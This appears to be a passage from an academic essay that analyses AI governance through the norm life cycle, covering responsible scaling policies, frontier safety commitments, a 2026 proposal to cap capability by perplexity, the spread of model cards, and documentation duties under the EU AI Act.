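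ARC Evals added the idea of stopping. This was the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, the organisation that had tested GPT-4's ability to copy itself, and it later became the independent group METR. During 2023 it consulted with developers about what it called responsible scaling policies, and on 26 September it published an explanation of them. A developer should state in advance which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to pause until the protections improved. A good policy would cover five things:

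- the limits, meaning the test results that would make it unsafe to continue;
- the protections needed to stay within them;
- the tests for catching warning signs early;
- the response if a model passed a limit, including a pause;
- the accountability measures that let others check whether the company had kept its word.

Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September. It defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level described what a model could do and set out the security and testing that Anthropic would need before going further. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework and said this had inspired its own approach. It is probably fairest to credit ARC Evals with the general design and Anthropic with the first working example, with help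 from ARC Evals on the tests.

ARC Evals was also a norm entrepreneur, because it wanted every frontier developer to adopt a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic took up the same role that autumn. At the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that these policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He hoped that companies would improve on one another's versions and that governments would turn the best parts into testing and auditing regimes with oversight.

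Some people who wanted regulation doubted that voluntary policies would help. Simeon Campos argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the policies fell short of ordinary practice in other industries. Governments might also mistake a weak voluntary policy for a solution. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, took this worry seriously. He wrote in October 2023 that he thought the policies made effective regulation more likely, and that he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they made it less likely. Several American states later made frameworks a legal duty, which supports Christiano's prediction but can't show what legislators would have done without the voluntary policies.

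The British government had meanwhile used its summit to get more companies to make public commitments. Before the meeting, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. On 27 October her department released a guide to nine areas of good practice, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their answers. The government had no power to demand these answers, but it could put them side by side so that readers could see where a company had written little.

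OpenAI used its answer to describe a policy it was still developing, which it published as the Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Neither title included "scaling", a word that critics had associated with racing ahead.

Four days later, as the next summit opened in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen initial signatories included Zhipu AI from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate mitigation. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds,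 it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

| Text | Who wrote it | Who pressed for it or convened | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | The White House, with the companies | The White House | Seven companies |
| Responsible scaling policy, September 2023 | Anthropic, drawing on ARC Evals | ARC Evals | Anthropic |
| Published safety policies, October 2023 | Each company, using the British government's headings | The British government | Leading developers |
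| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | The two host governments, with the companies | The British and South Korean governments | Sixteen companies |

At this stage the governments were mostly norm entrepreneurs with a very good platform, although they look like codifiers. They could bring chief executives to a summit, set a deadline and announce who had signed, but they could not punish a company that missed the deadline. Each company chose its own thresholds and could rewrite them afterwards, as some did. ARC Evals had a much smaller platform and depended on its technical reputation and on companies being willing to talk to it.

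It is harder to say why the companies agreed. A company that expects regulation has good reason to help write an early version of the rules, and one that already tests its models gains if its rivals have to do the same. These reasons are compatible with sincere concern about the risks, but they also explain why a company might sign in Seoul without having changed its views.

### The Rome Call

An earlier campaign had much more moral authority, but its requests were much less specific. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with moral questions, released the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

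In *The Rome Call and The Dynamics of Institutionalizing Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Pakpahan and Ermansyah (2025) use public documents and the norm life cycle to study the Rome Call. They identify the Academy as the main promoter and describe the workshop at which it brought experts together. Microsoft and IBM contributed resources and influence over policy. The FAO was interested in what AI could do for farming and food security. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued for "soft ethics", saying that overly rigid rules could stifle innovation. The paper also cites a suggestion that large technology companies join such initiatives to show that they are socially responsible.

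Almost everyone involved counts as a norm entrepreneur in this account, which makes the term less informative. It would help to know who drafted the principles and who persuaded whom, but public documents rarely record that. Pakpahan and Ermansyah also treat the Call as an example of the second stage, the cascade, because it aims to promote AI ethics worldwide. But any ambitious first-stage campaign has such an aim. Placing the Call in the second stage would require evidence that companies or states had begun to adopt it without anyone campaigning for it.

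They call it "unrealistic" to expect voluntary adoption without stringent regulation. Frontier safety frameworks are a partial counterexample, since competing companies published them before any law required it. The difference may lie in what each campaign asked for. A company can endorse "transparency" without changing what it does, but outsiders can check whether it kept a promise to publish a framework by February 2025. The Rome Call's breadth does help it attract a wider range of supporters. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the campaign in 2023, and they seem unlikely to have signed a list of model evaluations.

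Principles can also spread without much of a campaign. *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics* (Harrison, 2024) compared official EU and US documents from 2018 to 2023 and found that the American approach had moved towards the EU's idea of "trustworthy AI". Harrison attributes this mainly to emulation and competition. The Americans may have copied a useful phrase, or tried not to fall behind, without EU officials having to persuade them.

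### The proposal to limit superintelligence

Altman and Brockman began a campaign for a more demanding norm on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed that AI companies agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Superintelligence here means AI well beyond human ability. Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, quotes both principles.

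OpenAI's own post of May 2023 had raised a similar possibility, an agreed cap on the annual growth of frontier capability. The new version would cap the level of capability instead, and the cap could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. It measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, which are words or parts of words, the model's average loss is

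L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure of the next token as someone choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a better predictor has a lower score. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity that developers agreed not to go below.

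Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures along with the idea. He explained that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Altman and Brockman likewise said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

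These costs count in OpenAI's favour as a norm entrepreneur, as does its willingness to propose a limit that would bind itself. But OpenAI also has an interest in the limit. Altman and Brockman argue that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind, which gives a company a reason to want its rivals bound. The situation they describe also resembles Sunstein's, in which people keep quiet about a view until they know that others will join them.

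Anthropic ran its own campaign. On the same day as OpenAI's post, Amodei published a 4,000-word essay calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The company planned to let outside evaluators work inside it and check such figures.

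Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the data a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out.

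Kaplan's first objection to a limit on loss is that loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns from text, and misses reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. His second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He also wants to track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and their contribution to AI research.

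Outside reactions were similarly mixed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They also thought a developer could game the limit by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z", because such a model would predict ordinary text badly.

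Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the gap that Kaplan had in mind. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is far from certain that it would, especially once a cap left companies no other way to improve. Downes was harsher, calling the whole proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

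This norm is still at the first stage of the life cycle. Its promoters have platforms and a frame, human control of the future, but they have not settled what a company would have to do. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. ARC Evals had outlined answers to at least the first two kinds of question when it asked companies for scaling policies, by telling them to name their limits and arrange for outside scrutiny.

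The new norm also competes with older ones, including some that its own promoters hold. In the same post, Altman and Brockman write that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that they consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A company could cite these statements to justify refusing a limit.

One smaller practice, publishing a number that both companies used to keep secret, has already spread from OpenAI to Anthropic. When Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked him and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Kaplan then released Anthropic's curve, saying he was "responding in kind". Publishing the number does not commit either company to stop at any particular value.

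## When a practice spreads by peer pressure

In a norm cascade, later companies adopt a practice because their peers have. Without the early adopters, they would have adopted it later or not at all. Two companies that start publishing the same kind of document within months of each other are not necessarily part of a cascade, since neither may have influenced the other.

A rising count of adopters doesn't prove a cascade, because three other causes can produce the same count. Developers may each have the same practical reason to write the document. For example, anyone who shares a model gets questions about how to run it and may prefer to write the answers down once. Customers or a hosting platform may require the document. Or companies may expect a law and prepare early. Each cause should leave different evidence.

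| Cause | When companies adopt | What they write | What happens if one leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | Soon after their peers, without a new rule | Something recognisably like their peers' documents | Peers object, and the company explains itself |
| Same practical reason | When they meet the problem, whatever their peers do | Whatever their own users need | Users complain that the model is hard to use |
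| Customers or platforms | When the contract or upload process asks for it | Often the minimum required | The company loses the sale or cannot upload |
| Expected law | Near the dates when a law passes or takes effect | Text that follows the law's headings or cites it | Lawyers and regulators take an interest |

Peer pressure includes praise as well as complaints. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova, 2019) studies the bans on landmines and cluster munitions and argues that leadership ambitions and praise drove the early part of both cascades more than states copying their peers or campaigners shaming laggards. The first AI companies to publish cards may likewise have wanted to lead, and later ones to avoid looking careless.

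### Cards from the main developers

The dates below show when each company first published a card for its strongest general-purpose model at the time. I count cards in the appendices of research papers and on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models.

| Developer | First card | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2019, GPT-2 | Page in the code repository |
| Google | April 2022, PaLM | Appendix to a research paper |
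| Meta | May 2022, OPT-175B | Appendix to a research paper |
| Anthropic | July 2023, Claude 2 | Separate document |
| Mistral | September 2023, Mistral 7B | Short page on Hugging Face |
| xAI | November 2023, Grok-1 | Short web page without safety results |
| DeepSeek | November 2023, DeepSeek LLM | Page on Hugging Face |

The practice has lasted, though xAI later dropped it for a time. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found cards for 498 of them. The sample included models from Google, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. xAI published the *Grok 4.20 System Card* in April 2026 and has issued a *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. OpenAI still publishes system cards.

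Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put a norm's tipping point at adoption by one-third of the group. By that measure, the norm tipped in May 2022, when Meta became the third of the seven companies to adopt it. Adoption then sped up, which also fits a tipping point. The first three companies adopted in the 40 months after Mitchell and colleagues presented their paper, or about one every thirteen months. The other four adopted within the next 18 months, or one every four and a half months.

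But Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek did not exist until 2023, and Anthropic first released a Claude model to the public that March. None of them could have published a card for a flagship product much earlier, so the acceleration mostly shows that new companies were entering the market. These companies resemble the new states that gave women the vote in their first constitutions. A newcomer that copies established developers may well be responding to a norm, but the dates would look much the same if it published a card only because it found one useful.

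The date of the tipping point also depends on which companies we count. If we count only the three that were already operating in 2019, OpenAI alone made up one-third, and the tipping point moves back to November 2019. It moves later if a card must report tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reported such tests in the GPT-4 system card of March 2023, and Anthropic did so for Claude 3 in March 2024. Meta's card for Llama 3 covered chemical, biological and cyber risks in April 2024, so a third company had adopted the practice by then at the latest. With so few companies, the one-third rule can put the tipping point anywhere from 2019 to 2024, depending on choices that seem equally reasonable.

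### Counting models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face provides a much larger sample. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) collected 74,970 model repositories that 20,455 accounts had uploaded by 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. They found 32,111 model cards, which is 42.8% of the models, although the paper's main text gives 44.2%.

By that count, cards had already passed one-third. But norms apply to actors, and the actors here are the accounts that upload models. The 32,111 cards came from 6,392 accounts, or 31.2% of all accounts, which is just under one-third. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Whether the practice had reached the threshold on that day therefore depends on whether we count models, uploaders or downloads.

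Liang and colleagues also used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of cards, but limitations in only 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%. Among cards for the 100 most-downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appeared to come from software that builds a model and writes part of its card automatically, so a developer could disclose emissions without deciding to.

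Later counts found more cards, but the share has stopped rising. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reported that over 31% of models lacked a card in March 2025. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67.04% of 1.86 million models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found them for 66.4% of 3,030,698 models in September 2026. These studies mostly measure whether a file exists, which is a very low standard; the shortest card that Laufer and colleagues found was 11 characters long.

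#### The practical reason

Liang and colleagues tested whether cards bring in users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that received no new card. They estimated the effect as a difference in differences:

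effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before).

Subtracting the change in the control group removes any trend that affected both groups. Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% rise among the controls. In the second, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving.

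The experiment gives some support to the practical explanation. If a card sometimes attracts users, a developer has a reason to write one whether or not anybody else does. But that reason would not lead developers to describe risks. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, found that of 456,545 usable models in June 2024, 15.9% had documented evaluations and only 2.2% had documented risks. Among 789 models on a popular leaderboard, the higher scorers were less likely to document risks. Developers compete for one another's esteem on leaderboards, and they could earn it there with a high score without documenting risks.

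#### Platforms and customers

Hugging Face requires a card to run a "Space", its name for a hosted demonstration app, because the file contains the app's configuration. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that 99.5% of Spaces had a card, compared with 66.4% of models and 71.1% of datasets, for which cards are optional. The requirement probably explains the gap, since people who build demonstrations are unlikely to care so much more about transparency than people who build models, and quite a few people probably build both.

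Developers' tools explain part of the remaining share. Many developers adapt an existing model instead of training their own, and Laufer and colleagues traced which models on the site were adapted from which. Models linked to others in this way almost always had a card, but the parent model's card was on average about twice as long as the adapted model's. About 30% of the adapted models had cards labeled as automatically generated. So the card often spreads with the software, while developers put less effort into writing it.

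Customer demand is a less convincing explanation. If downloaders wanted safety information, the most popular models should have the fullest cards. Chae and colleagues counted safety and governance terms in the cards of the top 500 models and found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. The developer's identity mattered much more. Google's and Meta's cards contained many such terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained relatively few. This doesn't quite contradict Liang and colleagues, who compared the top models with the whole site, where many uploads are experiments that nobody else uses. People who download free models also differ from businesses that pay for access. VentureBeat, writing about Grok 4 for business readers, did mention that it had no model card.

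#### The expected law

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, between the last two counts, but the share of models with cards did not rise. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and Spaces mentioned the Act, or 0.033%. Developers can comply with the Act without mentioning it in a card, and many of the models are probably outside its scope. Still, most of these cards were plainly written for some other reason.

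When developers adopt a practice because of a law, they leave clearer evidence of their motive. In a discussion that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 explained that they had deprecated those models partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements".

Platform rules, software and practical benefits explain most of the pattern on Hugging Face, so a cascade is a poor description of the platform as a whole. A cascade might still describe the few companies at the frontier, which watch each other closely. For them, we can look at what happened when somebody broke the norm.

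### Three missing documents in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had published no safety report for the model, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. Google told journalists that it used experimental releases to gather feedback and would publish a model card when the model became generally available.

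Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, when the model was still a preview. It ran to six pages and promised a detailed technical report after the model became generally available, which happened in June. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called the card's safety information "meager", and that Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". At the end of August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay in publishing safety information. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the British government's AI Security Institute was among the model's outside testers.

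OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the site that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing, though he accepted that they were voluntary. By the time OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT a month later, it had released some safety results. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), which was worse than OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreaks that people had written.

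xAI launched Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration on 9 July 2025 but published no model card with it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called the model smarter than almost all graduate students in every discipline, Axios reported in *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). For *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) asked xAI whether a card existed or would follow, and the company did not respond. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote on X that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

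xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called it the company's first model card, and it was the first with substantial safety results, though xAI had used the name for its Grok-1 page in 2023.

### Who enforced the norm

Some of the sharpest criticism of xAI came from people at rival companies. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and a break from "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said it was customary to publish a system or model card. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as companies that did so. He credited Google even though its own card had been three weeks late in the spring. A cascade requires this kind of socialization,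 in which companies that comply are praised and the one that does not is criticized.

Marks and Barak work for xAI's competitors, so their employers stood to gain from the criticism. That matters less than it may seem, because the criticism could hurt xAI only if readers already thought a serious developer should publish a card. Marks also gave a reason unrelated to custom. He wrote that without a report, outsiders could not know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly or whether the results called for more safeguards.

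Customers complained too. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted the missing card while arguing that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok. The card mattered to him partly because it affected whether he could trust a supplier. The practical and peer explanations overlap here, since a company that loses its peers' respect may also lose business.

### Excuses, silence and public relations

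Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in how those who break it explain themselves. By this test, Google and OpenAI both recognised a norm of publishing cards. Google called its model "experimental", and OpenAI said its own was "not a frontier model". Both were claiming that the rule didn't apply to the model in question. Neither company said that cards were pointless or that it owed nobody an account of its tests.

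In response, critics at the newsletter Transformer pointed out that Google's own announcement called Gemini 2.5 Pro "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks", which put the model within the scope of the company's promises. OpenAI had published a *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) in February even though it described that model as a research preview, so at least one competitor did not treat an early release as exempt.

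OpenAI's excuse is easier to defend. Two days after GPT-4.1, it released a stronger model, o3, with a system card. But OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.1 described substantial improvements over GPT-4o in some kinds of coding, and paid graders preferred the websites GPT-4.1 built 80% of the time. People can reasonably disagree about whether a norm covers a model that is better than its predecessor but not the best available. If others accept such exceptions, the norm becomes narrower, and companies have an incentive to describe more of their models as experimental or ordinary.

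Even if a press office produces these excuses only to end a bad story, they are evidence of a norm among their audience, because an excuse can calm journalists, customers or lawmakers only if they think the company owed them something. They are much weaker evidence that the company accepts the norm.

Google's behavior when few people are watching, or when its excuse would let it do less, helps show what the company itself accepts, and its record is mixed. In a footnote to its index of *Model cards*, Google DeepMind explains that Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only". Hardly anyone reads such footnotes, so the company probably treats "experimental" as a standing category rather than one it invented to answer critics in April. But Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card after three weeks of criticism and before general availability, which was earlier than its own rule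 required. This suggests that outside pressure mattered.

OpenAI later did more than its excuse for GPT-4.1 seemed to require. In November 2025 it published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card for GPT-5.1, even though the safety measures were largely unchanged. The addendum included new tests of how the model responds to users in a mental health crisis or at risk of emotional dependence. The cases are not identical, because GPT-5.1 was a main ChatGPT model, but a company that saw cards only as a way to handle bad press could have released this update without an addendum.

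xAI's silence is harder to interpret. A company might recognise a norm and still say nothing, perhaps on its lawyers' advice or because its test results were poor. What makes the silence more telling is that xAI explained itself on other matters that month. It apologised after an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler. It also explained why Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and published the changes to its instructions. So xAI was willing to account for conduct that it thought people had a right to complain about, and in July it apparently didn't put a missing card in that category, even though it had signed the Seoul commitments the year before.

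The company has since adopted the practice, at least in what it publishes. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the day of that model's release, and its *Trust & Safety* page now promises detailed cards for each of its frontier models. Its peers may have shamed it into this, but it also had new legal duties. The Grok 4 card came eighteen days after the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated two days before California's new law took effect, states that the company complies with that law. Peer pressure may explain the Grok 4 card of August 2025, but the law is at least as good an explanation for the later cards.

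## What codifying means, tested on the EU AI Act

EU rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks) took effect eighteen days before xAI published its Grok 4 model card. They require developers to write technical documentation, but not to publish a model card. Most of the documentation goes only to regulators and to businesses that build on the model. Whether the EU codified the model card or created a different document depends on how firmly each part of the Act binds and how much of what it requires developers were already doing.

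### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides three scales for the first question. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the actors it addresses. Precision is how clearly it tells them what to do. Delegation is how much authority a third party, such as a court or an agency, has to interpret and apply the rule and settle disputes about it.

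The scales can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests bound its members and was quite precise, but it gave almost no authority to any outside body. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The American Sherman Antitrust Act, by contrast, is binding but vague, and courts have worked out over time what it forbids. Abbott and colleagues treat a law of this kind as almost equal to a precise one, because somebody has the authority to fill in the gaps.

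Drafters can also weaken a binding rule through its wording. The UN climate convention requires its members to limit greenhouse gases, but lets them take into account their own priorities and circumstances. A precise rule also isn't necessarily strict. If drivers normally do 50 miles per hour, "drive slowly" may slow them down more than a limit of 55.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately grade a rule without considering whether people obey it or whether its content is good. A non-binding declaration could have the same content as a statute. A high grade therefore shows only that developers have less freedom to ignore a law, not that the law made AI safer.

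### Existing practice and new rules

The second question has a precedent in international law. The International Law Commission is the UN body that drafts treaties for states to consider. According to its *About the Commission*, Article 15 of its statute distinguishes codification from progressive development. Codification is the more precise formulation of rules "where there already has been extensive State practice". Progressive development means drafting rules on subjects that the law has not yet regulated, or where practice is still thin.

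The statute makes this distinction "for convenience", and the Commission has never kept the two apart in practice, because hardly any topic is entirely new and putting a custom into words nearly always adds something to it. The distinction works better for single clauses than for whole laws. For the AI Act, we can look at the practice of developers instead of states and ask of each clause whether many developers already did what it requires.

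A codifier of AI safeguards may do both kinds of drafting in the same sentence.

### Binding and universal

A rule is binding if the law requires the actors it covers to follow it. A practice is universal if everyone follows it, for whatever reason. By the summer of 2025, almost every leading developer published cards for its strongest models although no law required it, so the practice was nearly universal but not binding. The AI Act's most demanding duties are binding but not universal, because they apply only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a computer's basic steps of arithmetic) belongs in this category, and only a few companies train models that large.

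The Act's other duties apply more widely, but they also have limits. An American or Chinese company is covered if it places a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), building the model into one's own product also counts as placing it on the market. The rules don't cover a model used only for internal processes if those processes are not essential to any product or service for others, nobody's rights are affected, and the model poses no systemic risk.

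### Where the EU text deals with documentation

The Act mentions model cards in *Recital 89*, and recitals explain a law's purpose without imposing duties of their own. The recital calls model cards and data sheets "widely adopted documentation practices" and says developers should be encouraged to use them, but it addresses only developers of free and open-source tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models". It is still evidence that legislators thought the practice already existed. "Widely adopted" was a bit of an overstatement, since fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a card in Liang and colleagues' count of October 2022.

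The European Commission's *Annex IV*, by contrast, lists what providers of high-risk AI systems must document. These are systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, or as safety components in regulated products. The list includes, "where relevant", datasheets that describe the training methods and the training data, including where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. Gebru and colleagues brought the term "datasheets" to machine learning to describe datasets, and the Act extends it to cover training methods.

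General-purpose models have their own rules under *Article 53*, which, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a provider to write two sets of documents. The first contains at least the items in Annex XI and goes to regulators on request. The second contains at least the items in Annex XII and goes to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. The first duty is slightly less strict than it sounds, because *Annex XI*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires its contents only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

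Article 53 exempts models under a free and open-source licence from both documents, unless they have systemic risk. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. Together with Recital 89, this leaves an odd gap. The developer of a modest open-source general-purpose model has no duty to write this documentation, and isn't among the people whom the recital wants to encourage. (The required information on use would normally appear in a card, though, so the exemption gives such a developer some reason to write one.)

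The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) fills in the details with a Model Documentation Form, which companies may complete to show that they have recorded everything required. Signatories must keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and answer a customer's request for further information within 14 days, unless the circumstances are exceptional. If a company fine-tunes someone else's model, its commitments cover only the modification. For models with systemic risk, the Code's Safety and Security Chapter also requires a safety and security model report, which the developer must send to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before placing the model on the market.

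Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 53 applies to companies whether or not they sign. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so the Form probably isn't why it published the Grok 4 card. The Code also states that adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
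|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 89 | None | Low: names two documents but not their contents | None |
| Annex IV | High, but postponed | High on most items | High: national authorities and, for some systems, outside assessors |
| Article 53 with Annexes XI and XII | High, with exemptions | High on facts about the model, low on its limitations | High since August 2026 |
| Model Documentation Form | A voluntary way to meet a binding duty | High: a list of entries | The AI Office assesses the result |
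| Safety and security model report | A voluntary way to meet a binding duty | Moderate: sets topics, leaves the argument to the developer | The AI Office assesses the result |

These grades are judgements, and Abbott and colleagues accepted that nobody could measure the scales fully. The entry for Article 53 has also changed. Between August 2025 and August 2026 it resembled the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which Abbott and colleagues classify as binding and precise but with little authority delegated to anyone to apply it. Since the Commission gained its powers, Article 53 has looked more like an ordinary statute.

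### The model card, section by section

The next table shows whether each of the nine sections of Mitchell and colleagues' template appears in the EU texts. The Form combines what Annex XI requires of every provider with what Annex XII requires for customers. It omits the extra material on systemic risk, which the Safety and Security Chapter covers. The last column gives the result for general-purpose models.

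| Model card section | Annexes XI and XII | Annex IV | In the Form? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | Release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence | Provider, version, hardware | Yes | Kept |
| Intended use | Intended tasks, suitable systems, acceptable use policy | Intended purpose | Yes | Kept |
| Factors | Nothing | Persons or groups on whom the system will be used | No | Dropped |
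| Metrics | Only for systemic risk | Metrics, and why they are appropriate | No | Kept for the riskiest models |
| Evaluation data | Type and provenance of test data | Test data and its main characteristics | Yes | Kept |
| Training data | Type, provenance and curation; for regulators, also quantity and selection | Datasheets | Yes | Expanded |
| Quantitative analyses | Detailed results only for systemic risk, with no breakdown by group | Accuracy overall and for specific groups, signed test reports | No | Kept in part for the riskiest models |
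| Ethical considerations | Methods for detecting bias in data; red teaming for systemic risk | Risks to health, safety and rights, including discrimination | Only the bias methods | Mostly dropped |
| Caveats and recommendations | A general duty to help customers understand limitations | Limitations, human oversight, instructions for use | No separate entry | Reduced to a general duty |
| *Not in the original card* | Computing power, training time, energy, reasons for design choices | Computing power, cybersecurity, monitoring after sale | Yes, for the items in Annex XI | Added |

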